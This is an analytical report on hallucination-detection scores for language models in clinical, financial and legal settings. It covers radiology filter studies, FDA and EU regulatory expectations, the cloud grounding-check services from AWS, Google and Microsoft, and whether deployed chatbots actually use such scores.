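The gains on the teaching images are less useful than they look, because the filter mostly removed the hardest type of question. Both models were fairly good at naming the scan type, plane and organ, which a radiologist can usually see at a glance, but very poor at naming the abnormality. Blocking every question about abnormalities, without any detector, would have withheld the same share of GPT-4.1's answers as the filter did (25%), and accuracy on the rest would have been 80.0%, compared with 76.1% with the filter. For GPT-4o,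 the same rule would have given 74.1%; the filter was more accurate than that but withheld more answers.

The filter released 31 of GPT-4.1's answers about abnormalities, and 28 were wrong, which shows the danger of repeated errors. In another case, GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer, "Noncontrast MRI", in all 15 samples, so the entropy was zero. A radiologist who assumed that released answers had been checked would be worse off than with no filter.

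More than half of the released answers on the hospital diagnoses were still wrong. GPT-4o answered only 29 of the 206 questions, too few to rule out that its improvement was due to chance. These results are probably optimistic, since the researchers had already picked the most informative slice from each three-dimensional scan. They describe the study as a proof of concept and say that radiologists should verify the answers in any safety-critical use.

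The check doubled the waiting time, from about three seconds to six. It cost 72 cents per question, 11 for the extra answers and 61 for comparing them. The comparison cost that much because the software tested every pair of the 15 answers in both directions, which takes 210 calls to the model. Comparing each answer only with the first member of each group, as Farquhar and colleagues did, would take 28 calls and cost about 8 cents when all 15 agree.

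### Clinical notes, incomplete questions and finance

Repeated sampling can expose medical errors that a reader would easily miss. Farquhar and colleagues report that one model, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D.

Clinical notes are harder to check. *Reverse Probing* (2026) tested detectors on existing summaries, so there was no original question to ask again. To adapt semantic entropy, the researchers prompted a model to explain each sentence of a summary ten times and measured how much the explanations differed. With two medical models, BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B, the adapted method scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on what appears to be AUROC, only a little better than guessing.

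One likely reason is that a false sentence can be clear. "The patient takes 40 mg daily" means the same thing whether or not the patient's record supports it, so ten explanations of it will probably agree. A grounding check, which compares the sentence with the record, seems better suited to the task.

*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) examines medical questions that leave out details the model would need to spot a risk to that particular patient. It calls the resulting uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the input rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. Many detection scores mix the two. If a nurse asks for a drug dose without mentioning the patient's weak kidneys, neither taking more samples nor using a stronger model will supply the missing fact. The assistant should ask about kidney function before it gives a dose, so a hospital needs a signal that separates an incomplete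 question from a doubtful answer.

In finance, a right decision can rest on a wrong reason. Pesaranghader and Li, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, describe a method called RACE that scores the reasoning and the answer together:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q)

Here Q is the question, H(R | Q) measures how much the reasoning varies between samples, and H(A | Q) measures how much the answers vary. The last term measures how closely the reasoning and answers are linked, and subtracting it avoids counting the same uncertainty twice.

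In one example, a model correctly rejects a mortgage application but cites an income-to-loan limit of 0.7 when the rule is 0.6. A score based only on the decision would miss this error, since the decision might be "reject" in every sample. RACE could catch it if the cited limit changes from sample to sample. If the model cites 0.7 every time, the reasoning looks consistent too, and RACE would miss the error. To catch it, the bank would need to compare the cited limit with the actual rule.

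The mortgage case is an illustration rather than a measured result. In the finance tests with GPT-5.4 described earlier, standard semantic entropy was no better than guessing, and the scores that did well on summaries differed from those that did well on questions. A bank might therefore need a different detector for each task.

In legal work, software can look up whether a cited case exists. To catch a misreading of a real case, it has to compare the claim with the text of the judgment.

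### From old cases to live use

Wienholt and colleagues ran a retrospective test on images that doctors had already interpreted, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Such a test can measure how many errors a filter catches, but not whether radiologists would tolerate a system that refuses to answer half of their questions, or whether they would trust the remaining answers too much. The researchers raise both questions and call for prospective studies, which follow a system while clinicians are using it.

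Some recommendations go further than this evidence supports. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Semantic entropy is easy to install, but it is not ready to protect patients, because 28 of the 31 answers about abnormalities that it let through were wrong.

*RadCLARE* comes closer to a test in daily work, though it concerns a different kind of tool. Its software looks for errors in Chinese radiology reports, and its developers trained it on 1.4 million reports. In 1,000 expert-annotated reports, it found 437 of 506 errors, and 88.3% of its flags were correct. The researchers also compared error rates before and after they introduced the software, and asked radiologists what they thought of it. A before-and-after comparison can mislead if staffing or workload changes at the same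 time, but it measures how many errors remain in the reports, which is what matters to a hospital.

A hospital could test a detection score in stages. It could first log scores for a few weeks without showing them, and have pharmacists grade a random sample of answers. If the score separated right doses from wrong ones, the hospital could turn on warnings in some wards and compare dosing errors there with those in the other wards.

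### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless the software meets four legal criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency applies them. The guidance isn't binding. To stay outside device regulation, software must:

1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces;
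2. work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines;
3. support a health professional's decision without directing it;
4. let the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

A model that interprets scans fails the first criterion, so a product built on the radiology filter would be a device. The nurse's assistant is less obvious. A single recommended dose normally fails the third criterion because it is a specific instruction, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

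In an emergency, the assistant would also fail the fourth criterion, because a nurse probably wouldn't have time to review the basis of the dose. FDA also notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, gets worse when people must act urgently. Whether a function is regulated can therefore depend on how soon someone has to act. FDA's leniency covers software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few standard measurements, but not software that predicts it for the next 24 hours. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives an alarm for stroke or sepsis as another example of software that remains a device.

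*5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, notes that FDA has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. A hospital can be fairly sure that a dosing decision for a patient in cardiac arrest counts, but less sure about a dose due in an hour.

For the fourth criterion, FDA's guidance recommends that developers give a general, plain-language description of how they built the software, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. FDA also recommends that each output include relevant facts about the patient and any "knowns/unknowns", such as missing or corrupted data. A line such as "kidney function not provided" would fit that description. FDA does not ask for a detection score on each answer, and "65% confident" would not serve the same purpose, because the nurse couldn't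 tell from it what is missing or where to look.

FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), marked "Not for implementation", sets out what developers should submit before they sell software that counts as a medical device. It too concentrates on general performance. FDA recommends that the labelling give measures such as AUROC and the share of cases detected, with confidence intervals, and separate results for important patient groups and for different thresholds. FDA also regards the uncertainty of a device's outputs as important, but suggests measuring it in studies that repeat the same test, not by attaching a score to every result.

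Under the draft, a developer who adds a score should explain it in the labelling, along with any other metric or visual aid that gives context to an output. FDA warns that explanatory displays can seriously mislead users if developers don't design them well and test them with intended users. For tools that help clinicians interpret images, FDA describes studies that compare clinicians' performance with and without the device. A similar study could test whether a certainty indicator helps.

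In the draft, FDA warns about devices that discard images they classify as low-quality. The warning applies closely to any system that withholds answers. In FDA's hypothetical example, two skin-disease apps use the same diagnostic model, but one discards more images. That app may look more accurate only because it has dropped the difficult cases. FDA suggests reporting the share of discarded cases and recalculating accuracy as if the model would have got all of them wrong.

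On that assumption, GPT-4o's accuracy in the radiology study falls from 76.3% to 36%, or 255 right answers to 706 questions. This worst case is too harsh, as about 110 of the withheld answers were right. The 36% is still useful beside the 76.3%, because it is the share of all questions for which a radiologist using the system would get a correct answer.

More specific US guidance may follow. On August 18, 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

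### What European rules ask for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, unlike the FDA guidance. Three of its articles are relevant to certainty indicators in high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to give the organisations that use a system clear instructions, including its accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires a design that enables people to oversee the system, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the instructions must state along with how the provider measured it.

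None of the three articles requires a score for each answer. A provider could use one to help people interpret the output under Article 14, but a score that people misread could make oversight worse. A single overall figure may satisfy the duty to state accuracy.

These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, according to a July report in The National Law Review. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

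European aviation guidance comes closest to requiring a certainty indicator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning includes, in its objectives for explaining a system to users, that the system should be able to indicate how reliable its output is. The guidance is not law, and the agency wrote it with narrower systems in mind than chatbots, such as software that finds a runway in camera images. Developers can test that software against thousands of landings where they know the runway's position, whereas a hospital testing a chatbot would first have to collect answers graded for correctness.

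## Whether detection scores are used in deployed products

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell services that compare an answer with supplied documents and return a number or a verdict, so a hospital that wants a detection score for its assistant doesn't have to build its own. It is much harder to find out who uses these services and whether a low score ever stops an answer from reaching anyone.

### What would count as evidence of use

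People who say that a product "uses" hallucination detection may mean any of four things.

| Level of integration | In the dose example | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The hospital could install or rent a detector | Published code, documentation or a price list |
| Switched on | The assistant's software scores its answers | The hospital's settings, bills or logs |
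| Acted on | The software withholds the 40 mg answer because of its score | Records that pair scores with actions, or a published threshold with counts of withheld answers |
| Shown | The nurse sees "low confidence" beside the dose | Screenshots or a help page, plus an account of how the operator computes the label |

A hospital can use a detection score to withhold answers without showing anyone the score, or show a score that doesn't affect which answers users see. A product may also claim to be certain without using a detector. When a writer for Plus, an online mathematics magazine, asked ChatGPT for the capital of France and how sure it was, it replied that it was "completely certain". That reply is only verbalised confidence, the model's own statement of how sure it is, so it doesn't show that OpenAI runs a separate check.

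Records from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, could show whether a detection score led the software to block an answer. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists what the software returns after each check, including the score, the threshold and the action, which is either "BLOCKED" or "NONE". A year of these records from a hospital would show whether its detector had blocked any answers that gave a dose, but operators have little reason to publish them.

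uqlm, CVS Health's package for scoring answers by their consistency, is certainly available, since anyone can download it. There seems to be no public record of CVS Health running it on answers that its customers or pharmacists receive. The company may well do so, but releasing the code doesn't prove it.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly tell users to check answers themselves, and neither company's help page on wrong answers mentions a score. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT may express high confidence in a wrong answer ("Confidence isn't reliability"). It advises people to treat ChatGPT as a first draft and to open the cited sources when accuracy matters. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* warns that Claude can produce convincing quotations with no basis in fact, and advises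 users not to rely on it alone.

Anthropic's advice to developers, *Reduce hallucinations*, also concerns what the model writes. It recommends explicitly allowing Claude to say "I don't know" and having it base its answers on direct quotes and verify its claims with citations. This may reduce errors and produce more hedged wording, but it doesn't give developers a confidence score on which to set a threshold.

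Google's Gemini came closest to a certainty indicator. As of March 2026, Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* described a "Double-check response" option, in a menu under each answer, that used Google Search to look for web content related to the answer's statements. Green highlighting meant the search had found similar content, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The software left statements unhighlighted if it couldn't evaluate them or if they weren't meant as facts. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a toolkit for designers, presents these colours as a good way to express uncertainty visually.

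The check could mark an obscure but true statement orange because the search found nothing, and a popular myth green because many websites repeat it. Users had to request the check, so it probably ran mostly on answers they already doubted.

Google appears to have dropped the feature since then. By October 2026 the help page had become *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which covers only links to sources. Google's *Release Notes* for Gemini contain no announcement of the feature's end in the entries from September 2025 to July 2026, so the reason isn't public. Low use, cost or a redesign could explain it.

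### Renting a grounding score

The cloud services for developers offer more hallucination detection than the chatbots, but they need a source text to check an answer against, such as a dosing sheet for a dose. They therefore can't check an answer that the model gives from memory.

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two scores between 0 and 1. The grounding score measures whether the source supports the answer, and the relevance score measures whether the answer addresses the question. If a user asks for the capital of Japan, "The capital of UK is London" may be grounded in the source but should get a low relevance score. In a hospital, the relevance score might flag an answer that correctly quotes the dose of the wrong drug.

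Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that treats each sentence as one claim and looks for passages that support it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding documents and giving them to the model along with the question.) The service's support score is roughly the share of sentences that the documents fully support.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* offers a fast mode that gives a yes-or-no verdict and a slower one that also explains what is unsupported. Microsoft recommends the slower mode for development and debugging. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the software also reports the proportion of the text that is unsupported.

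| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main output | Grounding and relevance scores | Support score, with citations for each sentence | Yes or no, with the unsupported share of the text |
| Threshold | The developer chooses one from 0 to 0.99 | 0.6 by default, for citations only | No setting |
| Stated latency | None | Under 500 ms | None |
| Longest answer | 5,000 characters | 4,096 words and full stops | 7,500 characters |

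These numbers measure different things. Suppose the assistant writes 20 sentences about a drug and only the one with the dose is wrong. Google's support score would be about 0.95, so a hospital that released everything above 0.9 would release the wrong dose. In Google's example, a correct sentence about the film *Titanic* and one that wrongly adds Brad Pitt to the cast score 0.54 together. Google can also score each sentence separately, and a hospital would do better to act on the lowest of those scores. Microsoft's proportion has the same weakness, but its yes-or-no verdict should flag the answer if the software detects even one unsupported passage.

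AWS describes its threshold in terms of confidence but doesn't say how often answers with a given score are correct. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a score to mean the share of an answer that is correct. That reading is roughly right for Google's score, as long as the documents are accurate, but wrong for AWS's.

The suggested thresholds are only starting points. AWS calls 0.7 reasonable for conversational and reasoning tasks on its newer Standard tier. Google's 0.6 only sets how strong the support must be before the software cites a passage, so it doesn't withhold anything. Neither number is based on what an error or a review would cost the hospital.

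A change of settings can also make an unchanged threshold unsuitable. On AWS's older Classic tier, anything the source doesn't state lowers the grounding score, including reasonable inferences and polite phrases. The Standard tier allows for these, so the same answer can score differently on each, and AWS tells developers to retest their thresholds if they switch. A developer can switch by accident, because updating a Standard-tier guardrail (AWS's name for a set of checks) without specifying the tier again resets it to Classic. The hospital might then start withholding many more correct doses.

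AWS warns that when an answer is streamed, the user can receive all of it before the software marks it as irrelevant. A hospital should therefore hold back answers about doses until the check is complete. With Google's stated limit of half a second, the delay would be tolerable in most cases, but a hospital using AWS or Microsoft would have to measure the delay itself.

The length limits could also cause problems. AWS accepts a source of up to 100,000 characters but a question of only 1,000, and a nurse could exceed the question limit by pasting in a patient's history. A discharge summary longer than about 800 words would probably exceed AWS's limit for answers, so the hospital would have to split it. Microsoft officially supports only English. In 2026 Microsoft still listed a preview version from September 2024 as the current one, and its explanations required a GPT-4 Turbo model from 2023.

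Price is unlikely to deter companies from using detection scores. AWS's Amazon Bedrock charges $0.10 per 1,000 text units for grounding checks, where a unit is up to 1,000 characters of source, question and answer combined. In the earlier cost example, a 2,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer total about 9,200 characters, or ten units, so each check costs a tenth of a cent. Checking all 10,000 daily answers would add $10 to the hospital group's $350 bill, far less than multi-sample checking would.

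Microsoft also bills by blocks of 1,000 characters and has a free tier of 5,000 blocks a month. Turbo360's guide to managing Azure costs gives the standard price as $0.38 per 1,000 blocks. If that is right and Microsoft counts the source text too, the same checks would cost about $38 a day. Google's guide doesn't give a price.

Accuracy is a bigger worry, because none of the three companies reports in its guide how often its check is right. Shelf's *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations* describes a test in which 73% of Microsoft's flags were correct, but the service caught only 35% of the hallucinated answers. At that rate it would miss about 32 of the 50 wrong doses in the 1,000-answer example. Shelf is a software vendor and its test is undated, so this is weak evidence about the current service, but it is still a good reason for a hospital to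 run its own test before paying for any of the three.

### The search for live deployments

AWS's claims about its customers suggest that some of them have turned on grounding checks. In Tech Brew's *Amazon’s new safeguards aim to cut down on AI fictions* (2024), Matt Wood, then a vice president at AWS, said that customers in regulated industries and elsewhere considered guardrails essential before putting a system into production. But Wood was promoting the product. "Guardrails" also includes filters for offensive content, banned topics and personal data, so a bank could rely on those without ever enabling the grounding check.

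Some examples in vendors' documents show which customers the vendors hope to attract, but they are not evidence of deployment. AWS's price list includes a "Medical Protocol Verification Engine" that uses a related AWS product, Automated Reasoning checks, to check treatment suggestions for 5,000 patient cases a month at a cost of $6.80. AWS names no company and includes the example only to explain how it calculates a bill. Microsoft suggests using its check on medical summaries, and its example is a summary that calls a patient Kevin instead of Jane, the name in the source.

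Operators of clinical-note, legal-research and public-service products don't seem to have documented a detection score in live use in enough detail for others to judge it. For a product that drafts clinical notes, a useful account would include the threshold, the share of notes that scored below it and what the software did with those notes. It would also include how many errors reviewers, preferably from outside the company, found in samples of both flagged and unflagged notes. Links to court judgments in a legal-research tool don't count as detection scores.

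The lack of public accounts is weak evidence that nobody uses these scores, because a hospital may treat its settings as confidential and a vendor may not want to publish how many errors its software misses. Buyers can ask for more information than the public sees, and a hospital choosing a product could reasonably refuse to accept "built-in hallucination detection" as a selling point without figures on missed errors.

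### Xing's economic argument

In September 2025, shortly after OpenAI proposed that tests should stop rewarding guesses, the researcher Wei Xing argued that consumer chatbots were unlikely to become more open about their uncertainty. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Estimating confidence takes much more computation than simply answering.
2. Users abandon a system that often admits doubt.
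3. Consumer products therefore won't adopt confidence estimates, since they have to be cheap and keep their users.
4. High-stakes systems can afford to, because their errors cost more than the extra computation.

The first premise is true of multi-sample checking. At the prices in the earlier example, ten extra samples of a short answer cost 15 cents, so a chatbot that gave a billion answers a day would spend another $150 million daily. A provider running its own models would pay less than these retail prices, but still several times the cost of answering once.

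Not all confidence estimates are expensive. Token probabilities and simple probes add almost nothing to the cost of an answer, and companies such as OpenAI and Google can use both on their own models. Even at AWS's retail price, a grounding check on a billion short answers would cost about $1 million. OpenAI also argues that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. For example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can respond "I don't know" to a question in Māori. This argument seems to be about the abilities a model needs, so it supports the reply to Xing only indirectly.

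A narrower version of the premise is still plausible, which is that the cheap scores aren't accurate enough to show to all users. Obeso and colleagues, for example, didn't consider their best probe ready for production. A grounding check can't work when a chatbot answers from memory, because there is no source text to compare the answer with. A company could reasonably conclude that the cheap scores weren't accurate enough and the better ones cost too much, although multi-sample checking, one of the more expensive methods, also did badly on some newer models.

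There is very little evidence for the second premise, that users would leave if a model often abstained. Xing asks what would happen if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30% of questions, but this is a hypothetical example and doesn't measure how many users would leave. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, but a benchmark doesn't measure how often ordinary users saw the model abstain or whether that drove any of them away.

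The survey evidence suggests otherwise, since most of the chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues surveyed wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure. Xing could fairly answer that people often ask for warnings and then choose the product that sounds more certain. A chatbot company could settle the question by randomly giving some users a version that admits doubt more often, then comparing how many people in each group still use the chatbot months later. Companies could do this easily, but none seems to have published such a result.

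The premise also conflates chatbots that abstain with those that give an answer marked "low confidence". People who would stop using the first kind might accept the second. Confident errors can also drive people away, as one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees expected.

The first conclusion fits what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini currently show, since their help pages describe no routine score. Gemini's double-check colours were a partial exception while they were available. Besides the economic reasons Xing gives, a company might leave out scores because people misread percentages, or because real scores did not improve decisions in the experiments. Neither of these reasons depends on computing costs or user loyalty.

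The second conclusion is right about affordability. If a wrong dose costs $500, a check that costs a tenth of a cent per answer pays for itself if it prevents one error in every 500,000 answers, as long as false alarms cost little. Extra sampling at 15 cents per answer would pay for itself if it prevented one error in about 3,300. But there is little public evidence that hospitals use such checks. Clinicians may also tire of systems that decline to answer, a risk that the radiology study didn't test.

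### What outsiders can't see

A consumer chatbot could already be using detection scores without showing them to users or mentioning them on a help page. If a draft answer received a low confidence score, the software could have the model search the web and try again, and the user would see only the second answer, perhaps after a slightly longer wait. The software might also send questions with low-scoring answers to a stronger model, or log the scores to choose training examples.

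An "I don't know" also doesn't show whether a product uses detection scores. The model may have learned to abstain in training, or separate software may have replaced its answer. In AWS's service, the developer writes one message for all blocked responses, so a user who reads "Sorry, I can't help with that" can't tell whether the cause was a low grounding score, a banned topic or an offensive word.

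Outsiders can put the same questions to a chatbot many times and measure its errors, abstentions and delays, but several designs could produce the same pattern. They would need the operator's logs, or an auditor who had seen them, to learn whether a detection score changed a particular answer.
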